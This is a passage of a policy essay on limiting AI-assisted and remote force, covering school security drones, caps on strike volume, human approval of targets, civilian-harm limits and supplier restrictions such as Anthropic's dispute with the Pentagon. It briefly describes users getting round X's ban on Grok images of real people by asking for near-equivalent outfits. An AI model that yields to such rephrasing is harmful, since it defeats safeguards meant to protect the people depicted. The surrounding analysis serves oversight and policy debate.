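Accounts of who decides when Mithril's drones use force are hard to reconcile. In April 2025, the company's chief executive, Justin Marston, told DRONELIFE (2025) that it was still working out when it would use the drones' weapons and who would take responsibility. In November, The Washington Times (2025) reported that only a sworn officer of the school district could authorise force. But The Colorado Sun (2026) describes a command centre in Texas whose staff stay in touch with the school and the police while deciding from second to second whether to spray or ram an attacker. The rules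 may differ between schools, or an officer may approve force in general and leave the details to the pilots. Which of these is true would affect who is responsible if a drone hits the wrong child.

The company wants to confront an attacker within 15 seconds, which leaves little time for approval. Operators still have some of the freedom to wait that supporters of remote force expect. A company director told AFP that if a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, operators can use the drone's radio to try to persuade the child to put it down. If the attacker is already shooting people, they go straight to ramming or gel.

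They also have to work out whether the alarm is real. According to The Texas Tribune's *Photos* (2026), staff investigate an alert while activating the drones. The company relies heavily on police and school officers to confirm the threat, and its staff also listen to the teacher's voice. The same director told The Colorado Sun that a "frantic and screaming" caller is strong evidence of a real attack, though a teacher who has mistaken a toy for a gun may scream too. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, worries that pilots could hit a fleeing student or a police officer.

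Use could also spread beyond shootings. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a student pulled a knife. That may be reasonable, but the threshold is lower than in the sales pitch. A written list of permitted uses, like the one Axon's board wanted, would at least make each added use visible. Some buyers have limited the weapon itself. Yona reports in *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?* that there was allegedly talk of adding Tasers and pellet guns, and that the school refused because they might hit the wrong person.

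No account up to October 2026 mentions anyone using the drones to respond to a real attack. Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, counts 13 American school shootings with injuries or deaths between January and 21 May, so nine schools will probably have none in a year. Florida's figures therefore can't show whether the drones save lives. If the company had to log and publish every alert, launch, spray and impact, the pilot could still show how often teachers raise false alarms and how often drones fly out for something less than a shooting. The Volusia Sheriff's Office says in *Volusia County Schools selected for pilot program using drone tech* (2025) that the results will help determine whether the programme expands statewide. Florida had approved another $564,000 by July 2026, before the drones had been used in a real incident.

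### Explicit instructions and clear prohibitions

With ION and the school drones, a person controls each shot. When software carries out a whole task, a person may only give the instruction, so the instruction is one place to put a check. In the dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues, far more people stayed honest when they had to write explicit rules for a program than when they could turn a dial towards profit. A software company could apply this by leaving out the dial. A debt collector would then have to state which people to pursue and on what evidence, and could not just tell the program to recover as much money as possible. The agency buying the software would probably have to insist on this design, because the people using it may prefer the dial.

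Participants in the dice experiments knew they were cheating, but many people who use force or coercion think they are entitled to. Robodebt's income averaging was an explicit rule, and officials applied it for years. Because the rule was explicit, government lawyers could see before the scheme began that it might be unlawful, but they had no power to stop it. An explicit instruction may therefore help an auditor or judge who can cancel it more than it shames the person who writes it.

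With weapons, even a clear instruction can be too broad. An order for a drone to fire at everyone holding a gun is clear, but it would include a shopkeeper who has just disarmed a robber. This is a good reason for the board's rule that a person must decide on each shot. Nobody appears to have tested whether police officers or soldiers ask for less force when they have to state exactly what they want.

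Laboratory evidence is stronger for prohibitions. Specific bans and detailed reminders of the rules made language models refuse more dishonest requests, although the effect varied between models. The company running the model can add such a ban without the user's help, but a user who dislikes it may be able to switch to another model.

People can also get round a ban by asking for something slightly different. After X barred Grok from showing real people in bikinis, users asked for bunny suits and transparent cloth. Axon's board proposed forbidding any use that the policy does not allow, which would prevent such workarounds but also block harmless uses that nobody had thought to list. That would make a chatbot very annoying to use, but it seems acceptable for a weapon.

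The digital rights group EFF finds a similar gap in the law. San Francisco changed its policy in 2022 to stop police from using deadly force through robots, and EFF wants bans that also cover Tasers, pepper spray and ramming. The Taser studies support part of this argument, because officers are more likely to use a Taser than a gun in an encounter that would otherwise have involved no force. But a complete ban would also rule out using the drone in place of a gun, the case that Axon's board found most persuasive. City councils and state legislatures would have to decide whether to allow that use, and courts would have to enforce the decision.

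### Caps on volume

An army could follow all of these rules and still carry out many more strikes than before, because its software finds lawful targets faster than analysts could. Shereshevsky and Shany fear this loss of restraint. The most direct remedy would be a cap that only a senior official could raise, such as a maximum number of strikes a day or debt notices a month.

No one seems to have tested a deliberate cap on force. The closest example is Australia's accidental cap before Robodebt, when officials could review only the discrepancies that looked riskiest. A cap might therefore improve the choice of cases as well as reduce their number. Alpert and his colleagues favored a narrower cap for police, of three shocks per person, but a department could keep to that limit and still shock any number of people. X's daily allowance for each Grok user had the same problem, since it did not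 limit the number of users.

An agency could set the cap at the number of cases its staff can check. Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours a day and a proper review takes two hours. They can check 40 cases a day, so the agency may act on no more than 40, even if the software proposes 500. To act on 80, it would have to hire ten more reviewers, which would bring back some of the expense that used to limit it. In Chicago in 2010, by contrast, Taser use outgrew the investigators' capacity, and they investigated a smaller share of cases.

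A cap of 40 strikes could also lead commanders to treat the number as a quota, or to drop larger bombs on fewer targets. A government would be reluctant to accept a cap in a war it might lose, especially if the enemy had none. Only its own commanders could enforce the cap from day to day. A cap on debt notices is more promising, because a legislature can impose it on a government department and a court can refuse to enforce debts from notices above the cap.

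### Approval by someone with the time to refuse

Most proposals for military AI require a human to approve each attack. The most comparable police rule, Chicago's requirement that supervisors approve Taser use, did little to limit that use. But those supervisors were approving shocks that officers had already given, on forms that contained little explanation. ION's lock would have let a supervisor prevent the shot. Nobody has tested the lock, so it is unknown whether supervisors would often have refused. They might unlock the weapon every time an officer says that a man has a knife.

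Approval is a better safeguard when the approver has time to check the target, and a large army can provide that time. If its officers get 20 seconds per target, as sources claimed about Lavender, someone has decided not to give them more. An inspector could use the system's logs to verify that officers took a minimum time, though an officer can leave a file open without reading it. Urgent attacks would need an exception, which might become routine.

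Approvers also need enough information to recognise a bad target. In the experiment by Shereshevsky and colleagues, participants given more detailed information no longer preferred human intelligence to the system's, but that doesn't show whether they judged the targets better. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are mistakes. Officers who approve 60 at random will let through about 12 of the mistakes. With more information, they might approve all 80 good recommendations and only 2 of the mistakes, which would mean more strikes but fewer mistaken ones.

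An army could measure officers' attention by inserting known mistakes into the queue and counting how many they catch. Before any attack, it would have to remove the mistakes they approved. This would test attention better than a timer. It would work equally well for a welfare agency, which could insert files of people who owe nothing.

Approvers should also not depend on someone who wants more approvals. Robodebt's managers judged the scheme by completed reviews and money saved, and officers who objected could not stop a debt. Approvers need the power to refuse a target without harming their careers. An inspector or court outside the chain of command would have to protect that power, because a commander who wants more targets has little reason to.

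### Stricter limits on civilian harm

Better approval procedures can remove mistaken targets, but they don't limit the number of lawful ones. Shereshevsky and Shany therefore suggest a stricter rule for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The current ban on excessive harm to civilians leaves commanders a lot of discretion. Under one version of the proposal, an AI-assisted strike would be presumed illegal if civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Under another, an AI-assisted strike could harm civilians only if it was aimed at a high-value target.

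These two versions would affect the total differently. With a threshold of three expected civilian deaths per strike, an army could make 50 strikes a day at that limit and kill about 150 civilians. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would also limit the number of strikes, because an enemy has fewer commanders than foot soldiers. But as Shereshevsky acknowledges, somebody has to define a high-value target, and an army under pressure could stretch the definition. He also warns that stricter limits could encourage the defending side to hide its fighters among civilians.

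The nearest counterpart in policing is the Armstrong ruling, which restricted Tasers to more dangerous situations. Taser use fell sharply afterwards, so a higher legal threshold for a tool can reduce its use. But officers also threatened people with guns more often, and an army might likewise switch to strikes planned without AI. If those strikes were less accurate, civilians could be worse off. Applying the stricter limit to every strike would avoid this problem, as well as arguments over how much software makes a strike "AI-assisted".

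The comparison with police is weakest on enforcement. Police departments changed their policies because people officers hurt, or their families, could sue. Civilians in a war zone can rarely sue the army that bombed them, and the army makes its own estimate of how many people a strike will harm. Governments could write the limit into a treaty or their own rules of engagement, but military lawyers and commanders would have to apply it during the war. No army is known to have tried such a limit.

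### Limits set by suppliers

A company that sells AI can set its own limits, possibly faster than a legislature could. X's restrictions on Grok probably explain at least part of the fall in sexualised images on the site. Axon kept facial recognition out of its products on the advice of its ethics board. But companies can also change their positions. Skydio, whose drones Axon now distributes to American police, had led people to believe that it would stop the military from arming its drones. EFF quotes Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, calling such bans "ultimately misguided." EFF concludes that whether American police arm drones depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on law.

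The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen when a supplier insists on limiting how a government uses its product. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026.

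The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence how its models behaved was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

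The power that worried the government resembles one that Axon's board considered essential, Axon's ability to disable the weapon if a police department abused it. An army has more reason than a police department to object to such a switch, because a company could turn off a system that soldiers were relying on in battle. There is also a democratic objection, because voters can remove a government but not a software company's directors. Still, if no law limits the use and the customer refuses any conditions, the supplier's refusal may be the only outside check left.

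Anthropic's conditions would also have left much AI-assisted force unrestricted. American forces used Claude with Maven to find and rank targets in Iran, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not obviously cover software that proposes targets for officers to approve. So even if the Pentagon had agreed to the conditions, it could have used Claude to produce many more targets than before.

The closest tested counterpart to a supplier that restricts its customers is a police department that restricts its own officers, but the department is better placed to enforce its rules. A police chief can discipline an officer who breaks them, whereas a supplier can only stop serving the customer, who may then buy from a competitor with fewer conditions. The supplier may not even learn of the abuse, since armies keep their targeting records secret. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would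 remove the competitor's advantage and give the decision to elected lawmakers, as nearly all of Axon's board wanted for the Taser drone.
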